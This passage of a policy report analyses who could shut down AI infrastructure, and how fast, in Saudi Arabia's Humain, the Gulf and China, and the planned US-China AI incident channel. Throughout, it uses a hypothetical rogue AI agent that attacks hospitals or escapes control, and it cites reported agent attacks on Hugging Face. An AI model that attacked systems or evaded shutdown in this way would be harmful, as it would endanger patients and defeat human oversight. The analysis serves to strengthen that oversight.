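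Most of the computing infrastructure that Humain might one day have to shut down has not been built yet. According to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), all of Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity in early 2026. Humain wants 3 gigawatts of its own by 2030, though it has also given a lower target of 1.9 gigawatts.

### The same owner at almost every layer

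Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, a year after announcing the plan. PIF kept 51%. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing its own computing and AI assets, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*.

The deal made Aramco the second shareholder in Humain, but Aramco is hardly independent of PIF or the Saudi state. The state owns more than 80% of Aramco directly, PIF and its subsidiaries own another 16%, and PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, has chaired Aramco since 2019.

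| Layer | Company | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI models | Humain | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% |
| Planned data centres | Joint venture of Humain and stc | Humain 51%, stc 49% |
| Network | stc, the largest telecom group | PIF 62% |
| Electricity | Saudi Electricity Company | PIF about three-quarters, Aramco about 7% |

The joint venture would build up to 1 gigawatt of data centres with center3, stc's data-centre subsidiary, starting with 250 megawatts. EnterpriseAM describes the agreement as a six-month memorandum of understanding, with most of the capacity depending on finding customers. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the sites will open.

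If they do, PIF would own about 26% of the venture through Humain and 30% through stc, or 56% in all. Aramco would own 25%, and stc's other shareholders the remaining 19%. PIF would have more control over the venture than a 56% stake alone would give it, because it holds the majority in both parent companies.

The state also controls the electricity supply. The Saudi Electricity Company runs the national grid through a subsidiary, and the energy ministry has promised Humain 16 gigawatts, according to *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026). That is more than five times what Humain plans to build by 2030. Officials could therefore have a site's grid supply cut, although its backup generators would keep the computers running.

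Some of Humain's lenders are also state-owned. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the National Infrastructure Fund, whose chairman is the economy minister, agreed in November to lend the company $667 million. Humain will spend the money on AI chips, substations and grid connections.

### What PIF can do as a shareholder

With 51% of the shares, PIF can normally replace Humain's directors, and the new directors can then dismiss the chief executive, Tareq Amin. PIF and Aramco can also refuse to put in more money. That would stop Humain from building new data halls but leave the finished ones running, at least until the company could no longer pay its bills.

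The agreement between the two shareholders is not public. Aramco may have a veto over large investments or changes to the company's rules, but switching off servers doesn't usually require a shareholder vote.

PIF can't itself switch off a Humain data center. It manages investments, and there is no sign that its staff have accounts on Humain's cloud control plane. An order from the fund would have to go through Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, to his engineers.

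As chairman, the crown prince can call Amin without consulting PIF's investment staff, which makes that route much shorter. In an interview about Humain's building plans in *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026), Amin said, "If I get asked by His Royal Highness to accelerate, I will absolutely accelerate." This is good evidence that he follows the crown prince's instructions. An order to cut off paying customers would be harder to obey than an order to expand, but Amin would probably obey both.

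The oil industry offers a precedent for a Saudi order to shut down AI infrastructure. In July 2023 the government cut the country's oil output by a million barrels a day to support prices. Aramco carried out the cut and lost the sales, although it had been listed on the Riyadh stock exchange since 2019 and had many private shareholders. In January 2024 the energy ministry told Aramco to abandon a plan to expand its production capacity, and the company did.

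Aramco obeyed the state's order to cut oil production, which suggests that Humain's managers would not resist a stop order either. But an emergency shutdown would be harder to arrange than the oil cut was. Saudi law explicitly lets the state set oil production, and officials announced the cut about a month ahead. Aramco also operates its own wells, while Humain will not operate all the machines in its buildings.

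### Foreign companies at the controls

Humain runs its own cloud and uses it to sell access to AI models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download. Its engineers could stop a program there in minutes.

At other sites Humain is mainly a landlord. Amin told Martin that the company builds data centres to order for hyperscalers, which buy the chips themselves. A customer that owns the chips will almost certainly run the software on them too. Humain could then cut the power to a whole hall, but to stop a single program it would have to ask the customer.

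The announcements about individual partners leave out most of what matters for a shutdown:

- **Amazon** is investing over $5 billion in an "AI Zone", a dedicated cluster of data centres, according to *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's directory of AI policies. The entry does not name the operator. Amazon runs its own cloud regions elsewhere and would probably run this one.
- **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed with Humain in November 2025 to develop a site of about 500 megawatts. It is not publicly clear who will have administrator access, but xAI runs its own large clusters in the United States.
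- **AirTrunk**, a data-centre company that belongs to Blackstone and Canada's public pension investor, will finance, develop and operate sites with Humain. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) puts the initial investment at about $3 billion.
- **Cohere**, a Canadian model developer, will get at least 50 megawatts of dedicated computing from Humain, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Cohere could stop its own models, and Humain could presumably suspend the servers underneath.

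Unlike the other three, AirTrunk runs buildings as its business, so its staff might control the breakers and generators. That would put a foreign-owned company in charge of the physical shutdown as well. But the staff would be working in Saudi Arabia, where the police could order them to open a breaker.

The state also owns shares in one of these customers. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, before the company became part of SpaceX, and PIF has disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX. SpaceX is worth more than a trillion dollars, so this small stake lets the Saudis raise concerns with Musk but gives them no control over xAI's engineers.

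Humain is also spreading its data centres across the country and strengthening their defences after the Iranian attacks on sites elsewhere in the Gulf. As in the UAE, scattered sites would be harder to shut down at the same time.

### The regulators' powers

Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The Saudi Data and AI Authority publishes guidance instead. In July 2026 it launched a national framework for identifying, treating and monitoring AI risks, which Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes as a reference for government bodies and companies. Such guidance could help a company prepare for a shutdown, but nobody could use it to order one.

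Two other regulators deal more directly with computing infrastructure. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) oversees cloud computing and data centres, and the National Cybersecurity Authority enforces security rules. CMS describes both as active in incident response, so they would probably be among the first officials to hear about an AI agent attacking hospitals.

Cloud providers have to register with the CST. Saudi Arabia's 2022 telecommunications law appears to let the CST suspend a company's service as a penalty for breaking the rules. But a penalty normally follows an investigation, and it is uncertain whether the CST could use this power to demand a stop within minutes. The CST is not known to have suspended a cloud company over an AI system.

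The lack of a written emergency power would do little to constrain the crown prince. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework* (2026) notes that he chairs the Cabinet as prime minister, and the country has no elected legislature that could object. A regulator on duty at night might be more hesitant, because that official would have to rely on a company's cooperation or find a superior.

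### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the CST published in April 2025, would give some foreign operators a legal right to refuse. It would allow "data embassies", which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines as data centres in one country but under the legal control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first one in 2017.

The draft calls these sites hubs, and each can be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes three types. The last column of this table is an inference from the powers each type would have.

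| Type | Who runs it | Whose law applies | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government | Set by treaty, with immunities for staff, premises and equipment | The foreign government |
| Extended hub | A foreign company whose government vouches for it | The foreign country's | The company or its government |
| Virtual hub | An approved cloud provider | The customer's home country's, for the customer's content | The provider, the foreign authorities or, in some cases, Saudi officials |

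A virtual hub would give Saudi officials the most discretion. They could "take action" if they reasonably believed that hosting a customer's content might harm the kingdom or any other state. Hosting an AI agent that was hacking hospitals would qualify, even if all the hospitals were abroad. The summary does not specify what action officials could take, so a provider could argue for blocking one account instead of shutting down the hub.

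A private hub would be much harder for Saudi authorities to stop. Bird & Bird's *KSA* notes that the foreign government would have sovereign immunity. If the treaty gave the building the same protection as an embassy, Saudi police could not enter without permission. Officials might cut the electricity from outside, but this could break the treaty, and the hub would switch to its generators.

The Council of Ministers (the Cabinet) could end any hub agreement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down. Pinsent Masons reports that the law's provisions would still apply for at least 120 days to give customers time to move their data, so a shutdown would not be quick. According to Al Tamimi & Company (2025), the 120 days are for virtual hubs, while private and extended hubs would keep their privileges for as long as their treaties specify.

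Saudi officials could also try to justify an immediate stop by citing a clause in the draft law, under which nothing in the law may prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. The foreign government would reply that its treaty does not allow this. The two governments would have to settle the dispute themselves, probably while the agent was still running.

The problem is hypothetical for now because the government has not enacted the draft, according to CMS. The public consultation closed on 14 May 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* explains that the draft lets the Council of Ministers choose a supervising authority. It is therefore unclear which office a foreign government would contact.

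### What Washington allows

Humain depends on American permission for its best chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The announcement didn't make clear whether that limit applied to each company or to both together. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a 1-gigawatt site needs about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would be enough for only about 70 megawatts.

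Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not publish. The reports could help American officials find a dangerous program, depending on what Humain must include in them. No public information indicates that the requirements let anyone in Washington order a shutdown.

Another American condition does affect daily operations. Humain may not let Chinese companies train their most advanced models on its machines, although it may run finished Chinese models for customers, as Amin told Martin. To comply, Humain has to know who its customers are and roughly what they are doing, and be able to cut off any who break the rule. Those abilities would also be useful in an emergency.

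Saudi Arabia lacks the favoured export status that the UAE received in July 2026, so Humain needs licences for chips that G42 can currently buy without one. Washington therefore has more opportunities to block chip sales to Humain than to G42. Amin says the agreement between the two governments gives his company access to all the chips it needs. A refusal would affect only future deliveries.

Humain is trying to make itself less vulnerable to American decisions about AI models. When Martin asked about the temporary loss of access to some American models, Amin said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were his short-term way to "guarantee sovereignty". Washington cut off Saudi users' access to Fable 5 by writing to Anthropic, but it could not withdraw an open-weight model that Humain had already copied onto its own servers.

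### Would outside investors refuse a stop?

PIF wants the companies it owns to need less of its money. Amin told Martin that he aims to raise 70% of Humain's financing from outsiders and 30% from shareholders, and that he is getting close. Hancock reports that the company was also seeking investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund in September 2026. Amin has said he wants to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no firm timetable.

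Chips may be another reason Humain is seeking outside capital. Mohammed Soliman, an adviser on AI infrastructure, told Hancock that such capital would help the company prepare for a deal with Washington like G42's, which may involve American owners.

New shareholders could do little to prevent an emergency stop as long as PIF kept control. They could complain, sell their shares or perhaps sue, and if Humain listed in New York, it would have to explain a costly shutdown to investors. But Aramco's private shareholders did not prevent the oil cuts, and Humain's would be in much the same position.

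Lenders could make Humain's managers more hesitant to carry out a shutdown. Humain borrows against contracts in which large technology companies promise to buy its computing capacity. If a shutdown lasted long enough for customers to stop paying, Humain might be unable to repay its loans. Lenders to large projects often have the right to bring in a new operator after a default, though the terms of Humain's loans are not public. This risk would give a manager a reason to ask whether the whole hall had to be shut down, especially since Amin says customers buy all of the company's capacity before it opens. It would not let a bank keep a server running against the crown prince's wishes.

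Foreign operators are a more serious obstacle to a shutdown than foreign investors. While a pension fund that owns a tenth of Humain can only object to a stop order, a hyperscaler that owns the chips and holds the passwords can refuse to carry it out. Humain would then have to cut the power to everything in the data hall.

### A rogue agent on Humain's servers

If the agent attacking hospitals were running on Humain's own cloud in Riyadh, the cybersecurity authority or the CST would probably contact the company first, and the crown prince could settle any doubt by calling Amin. His order would rest more on his authority as prime minister and chairman than on any particular statute. Humain's engineers could stop the agent within minutes of hearing from Amin, though no public record shows how long it would take officials to reach the crown prince or persuade him to act.

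PIF and Aramco ultimately answer to the same man, so nobody in the chain of ownership would have much reason to refuse a shutdown order from him. The weakness is that junior officials and managers may wait for him to give it. If he were asleep, travelling or unconvinced, it is unclear who else would feel free to shut down a company he chairs.

If the agent ran on chips that an American hyperscaler owned, the options would be much the same as at Stargate UAE. The American company could stop the agent at the request of the Saudi or US government, and if it refused, the building's staff could cut power to the data hall.

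The crown prince could let Humain's own servers restart at any time. At an American hyperscaler's site, he could restore the power, but the company would decide whether to restart its servers.

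## Would officials use the power in time?

The Saudi crown prince could probably stop Humain's own servers with one phone call, and the Party's leaders could do the same to China Telecom's. Neither power helps until someone senior hears about the danger, believes it and accepts the losses that stopping would cause.

### The argument for state direction

State control should make a shutdown faster once leaders have decided on one. Managers who owe their jobs to the state rarely refuse its orders, and courts are unlikely to delay them. Where one owner controls the cloud, the building and the network, officials who fail at one layer can move to the next without negotiating with another company. In June 2026, Anthropic delayed Washington by about four hours by refusing a phone request to withdraw its models. The chairman of a Chinese carrier would have been very unlikely to refuse.

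In aviation, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did. On 10 March 2019 a MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, less than five months after another crashed in Indonesia. The next morning China's aviation regulator told the country's airlines, the largest of them state-owned, to ground their MAX jets by 6 p.m. Investigators had not yet found the cause, but the two crashes looked alike. The American regulator said it had no basis for a grounding, and private American airlines flew the plane until 13 March.

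An AI emergency would require the same willingness to act on a suspicion. But the Boeing 737 MAX was an American product, so grounding it did not hurt a Chinese manufacturer. Officials may find it harder to stop their own country's technology.

### The owner's reasons to keep running

China's government has much to lose if its AI industry fails. The legislature's annual session in March 2026 elevated computing power to a foundational national resource, according to Nye and Sun. In a 2024 article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argued that China's AI rules give the public little protection and serve mainly to signal the government's support for the industry. She warned that such leniency could lead to accidents.

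In the Gulf, the officials who would judge a threat have a personal conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon would do so as the UAE's national security adviser, but he also chairs the company that would lose money if he took the threat seriously. The Saudi crown prince has the same conflict with Humain.

Governments have dealt with the conflict between promoting and regulating an industry before, in nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires member countries to separate the body that regulates reactors from any body that promotes them. No treaty requires the same separation for AI.

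The nuclear industry also provides some evidence of how state and private owners behave. Five days after the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, China's State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones, which kept running. The suspension was a sacrifice because the industry was state-owned and a national priority, and approvals did not resume until the following year.

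In Japan, Prime Minister Naoto Kan wanted to close the Hamaoka plant, which stood on a coast where seismologists expected a large earthquake. He had no legal power to order it, so on 6 May he asked the owner, the private utility Chubu Electric. Its board agreed three days later, and both working reactors were off by 14 May. The two cases suggest that a state owner will give up expansion much more readily than it will shut down machines already in use. They don't prove that private owners are more willing to stop, because Hamaoka was unusually exposed.

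Private AI companies also have strong reasons to keep a model running, because withdrawing it loses them revenue at once and may lose them customers to a rival for good. But a government that doesn't own the company can overrule it, as the Commerce Department overruled Anthropic. If the state owns the company, the officials who should overrule its managers may have set the targets those managers are trying to meet.

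On the other hand, a disaster hurts a state in ways it doesn't hurt a company. Public hospitals treat most patients in China, so an AI agent attacking them would hurt the government far more than losing a night of computing. The conflict of interest should therefore matter little when officials need to stop one destructive program. It would matter a great deal if scientists asked for a long halt to training because the next model might be dangerous, since officials would have to accept a certain loss to prevent an uncertain harm.

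Barnett and Scher compare a US government project to build advanced AI with lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the government project and high under private companies, but the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. Both researchers favour an international halt, and their ratings are judgements about the United States. Their reasoning still applies to other countries, because a government that is racing its rivals has a motive to ignore warnings. Barnett and Scher leave open how a government project would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

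### What Wuhan's officials did not pass on

Leaders willing to stop a dangerous system still depend on subordinates to tell them about it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national disease-control centre. It was supposed to prevent local officials from withholding bad news.

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. Local health officials had hospitals clear cases with them instead of reporting freely through the reporting system. They also applied narrow criteria for counting a case and discouraged doctors from speaking out, as the political scientist Dali Yang describes in *Wuhan* (2024). On 3 January 2020, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues. The official count stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, while the provincial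 legislature held its annual meeting. In a 2020 study of the failed early warning, Edward Gu and Lantian Li put much of the blame on officials' suppression of professional communities.

Wuhan's mayor later said he could not release information without authorisation from above, and national officials share the blame. A team of experts from Beijing had reached the city by 31 December. On 14 January the national health commission privately warned provincial officials of a serious threat, but the public did not learn until 20 January that the virus spread between people.

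The Chinese state could have closed Wuhan weeks before its leadership decided to. Officials announced at about 2 a.m. on 23 January 2020 that the city of 11 million people would close at 10 a.m. to contain Covid-19. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its restrictions a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier.

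China's deadlines for reporting cyber incidents became much tighter on 1 November 2025, when measures from the CAC took effect. Most network operators have four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. If the incident is in the top two grades of severity, the provincial office has one more hour to tell Beijing. Regulators can punish an operator more heavily if a late or false report leads to serious harm, and can be more lenient with one that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

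Deadlines alone may not work, because local officials bypassed the SARS-era reporting system. A company also has to grade its own incident first, and could choose a grade that doesn't require a report. Alibaba Cloud missed the two-day deadline for reporting the Log4j flaw by almost two weeks.

An AI agent breaking into hospitals would be harder to hide than the first cases of a new disease. The hospitals would see the intrusion, and those outside the data centre's province would report it to their own officials, who have no reason to protect that province. Concealment is more plausible when a model behaves alarmingly during training, because the only witnesses may be engineers whose managers have promised results.

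Private companies hide bad news as well. Uber concealed the theft of data on 57 million people for about a year, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to federal regulators omitted the dragging, and California took three weeks to suspend the company's driverless permits. Other companies fail to notice problems, as when OpenAI went four days without noticing its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

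The United States has an advantage here, mostly because independent firms, journalists and courts can all bring bad news to the government, not because its companies are more honest. Amazon and at least five other companies called officials about Fable 5 within a day. Chinese firms compete fiercely and could inform on each other too, but a reporter or engineer who publicly embarrassed a national project would take a bigger risk in China.

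### Four agencies and one incident

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam, for *Policy Making in China* (1988). They found that ministries of equal rank could not give each other binding orders, so they bargained, often for years, and referred unresolved disputes to the top leaders. Scholars call this pattern fragmented authoritarianism. In 2009 Andrew Mertha added that journalists, activists and sympathetic officials could exploit these divisions to delay a dam.

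The same pattern affected an order to an internet company in November 2009. The state publishing regulator told NetEase, which operated the online game World of Warcraft in China, to stop charging players and signing up new ones. The culture ministry publicly replied that the regulator had overstepped its authority, and the game stayed online.

At least four bodies could have a say in an AI emergency:

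| Body | Why it would be involved | What might make it hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Coordinates cybersecurity and regulates chatbots | Depends on others for control of the network |
| MIIT | Licenses cloud companies and carriers | Also promotes the industry |
| Police ministry | Investigates hacking and can detain suspects | May want to preserve evidence before a shutdown |
| NDRC | Plans the national computing network | Would have to explain missed targets after a long halt |

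The last column is an inference from each body's job. For a single rogue agent, the overlap could help, because any of the first three could call the company and none would want to defend an attack on hospitals. But each might assume another had already called. If a halt lasted longer, the NDRC and MIIT would have more to lose, and the bargaining that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described would be more likely.

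In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Zhang argues that Chinese regulators do little about technology companies while the leadership favours growth, partly because companies lobby them and bad news reaches the top late. When leaders finally signal alarm, agencies compete to show zeal and go too far. The leadership then retreats once the economy suffers. Her model fits the campaign against Alibaba and its rivals after 2020. If it also holds for AI, officials would start a shutdown late and close more than they need to.

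Xi Jinping has tried to reduce the fragmentation by putting party commissions above the ministries. The CAC also serves as the office of one such commission, which Xi chairs, so its officials can claim his backing in a dispute with MIIT. This should help in a crisis big enough to reach him, but it helps less when a provincial official has to act at night. Local governments can also still delay, as some did over bitcoin mining.

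Preparations for talks with Washington suggest that no single body in China is yet responsible for the subject. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Beijing needed about a month of internal consultation to decide which ministries would send officials. Choosing a delegation is not an emergency, and governments everywhere are slow at it, but an official who noticed signs of danger would be relying on the same ministries.

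### A few men in the Gulf

The Gulf states have the opposite problem, because very few people make the important decisions. Steffen Hertog's *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (2010) describes an older Saudi state made up of fiefdoms, each tied to a senior prince, that barely coordinated with each other. Mohammed bin Salman has since brought most of them under his own control. He can settle with one phone call a dispute that might occupy several Chinese ministries, and Tahnoon can do much the same at G42.

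Saudi Arabia can use this power in time only if the right person is available and well informed. In 2024 King Salman decreed that the Cabinet could meet when both he and the crown prince were away, chaired by its eldest member descended from the founding king. The decree provides a substitute to lead Cabinet meetings, but nobody has publicly named a substitute with authority to shut down Humain's servers.

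A small circle can be as badly informed as a large bureaucracy. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that an internal audit had found managers manipulating the finances of Neom, a desert city owned by PIF, with the crown prince as chairman. Executives had put unrealistic assumptions into the business plan, which disguised how far costs had risen. An engineer at a company with the same chairman might hesitate to report that its newest model was out of control.

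A ruler could easily reduce this risk by giving named duty officers permission to stop a program first and explain later. There is no public sign that duty officers at G42 or Humain have this permission.

### A power that leaders can turn on critics

Officials who can stop a dangerous AI system within minutes can also stop one that annoys the government. Xinjiang's ten-month internet shutdown also kept residents from telling the world what was happening. Many people now use chatbots to look up news and write to officials, so taking one offline during a protest would silence them in a similar way. No independent court in China or the Gulf is likely to object in time.

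The United States has laws against government retaliation, but they work slowly. Six months passed between the Pentagon's ultimatum and a judge's ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

Political misuse would also make real emergencies harder to handle. Engineers who have seen officials cite safety for other purposes will want proof before they obey, and providing it takes time. Leaders might also protect a dangerous system because it helps them watch or outmanoeuvre their opponents. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the ways a national AI project could fail.

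Requiring a judge's approval before every stop would remove much of the speed that makes state control attractive. A better compromise is to let officials act at once but make the order expire within days unless an independent body renews it. The proposed American AI Kill Switch Act provides a partial check by letting companies appeal after they obey, while China's Cybersecurity Law sets no limit on how long a regional cut-off can last.

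### Whom would Washington call?

An AI agent on a Chinese server could attack hospitals in Ohio as easily as hospitals in another Chinese province. American officials would then need to find someone in Beijing who could get it stopped. For more than two years, they had no official AI dialogue to help them find that person. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last one took place in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start another when they met in May 2026.

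According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the United States treated AI as a security problem in the 2024 talks, and the National Security Council and the State Department led its side. China saw the talks more as a way to steady the wider relationship, with the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the science ministry in supporting roles. A commentary from Fudan University explains that trade negotiators have since taken over much of the work because they meet often and already have a working channel.

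On 20 September 2026 in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). During the state visit that followed, Xi said that AI development must always be "under human control", while Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

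Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records an agreement to set up an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this alongside the White House text, which is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

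Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent suggested that each side could quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Asking the other side to shut down its model is different from warning it about one's own, and neither government has promised to act on such a request.

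Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the interview, he put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the first version would require human involvement in a small drone strike.

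| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | Official text, September |
| AI dialogue | Same fact sheet | Same text |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November | Xi's remarks in the official account, 19 November |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | Not in the official account of the meeting |

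Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but it quotes no remark by Trump on AI. Xi's call commits neither country to anything specific. Nine days earlier, Bessent had similarly spoken of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. That understanding is the weakest of the four commitments because it rests on one American official's account.

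A channel could be useful even without a promise to shut anything down. One Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A prompt call from Beijing saying that an agent had escaped and engineers were trying to stop it might prevent an American counterattack. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, experts from the two countries have rehearsed such scenarios in unofficial talks, where they also try to agree on what "loss of control" means.

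Officials also have to answer when another government calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

If Bessent reached He Lifeng about the agent attacking Ohio's hospitals, the vice-premier could decide which agency was in charge and have it call the cloud company, because he outranks the ministers and the carriers' chairmen. He would first want evidence, and might suspect the Americans of trying to get a Chinese data centre closed for other reasons.

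A call from Beijing to Washington might achieve less. If an agent on an American cloud were attacking hospitals in China, Bessent could not order the cloud company to stop it. He would have to ask the company's executives, or persuade the Commerce Department to find a law that applied.
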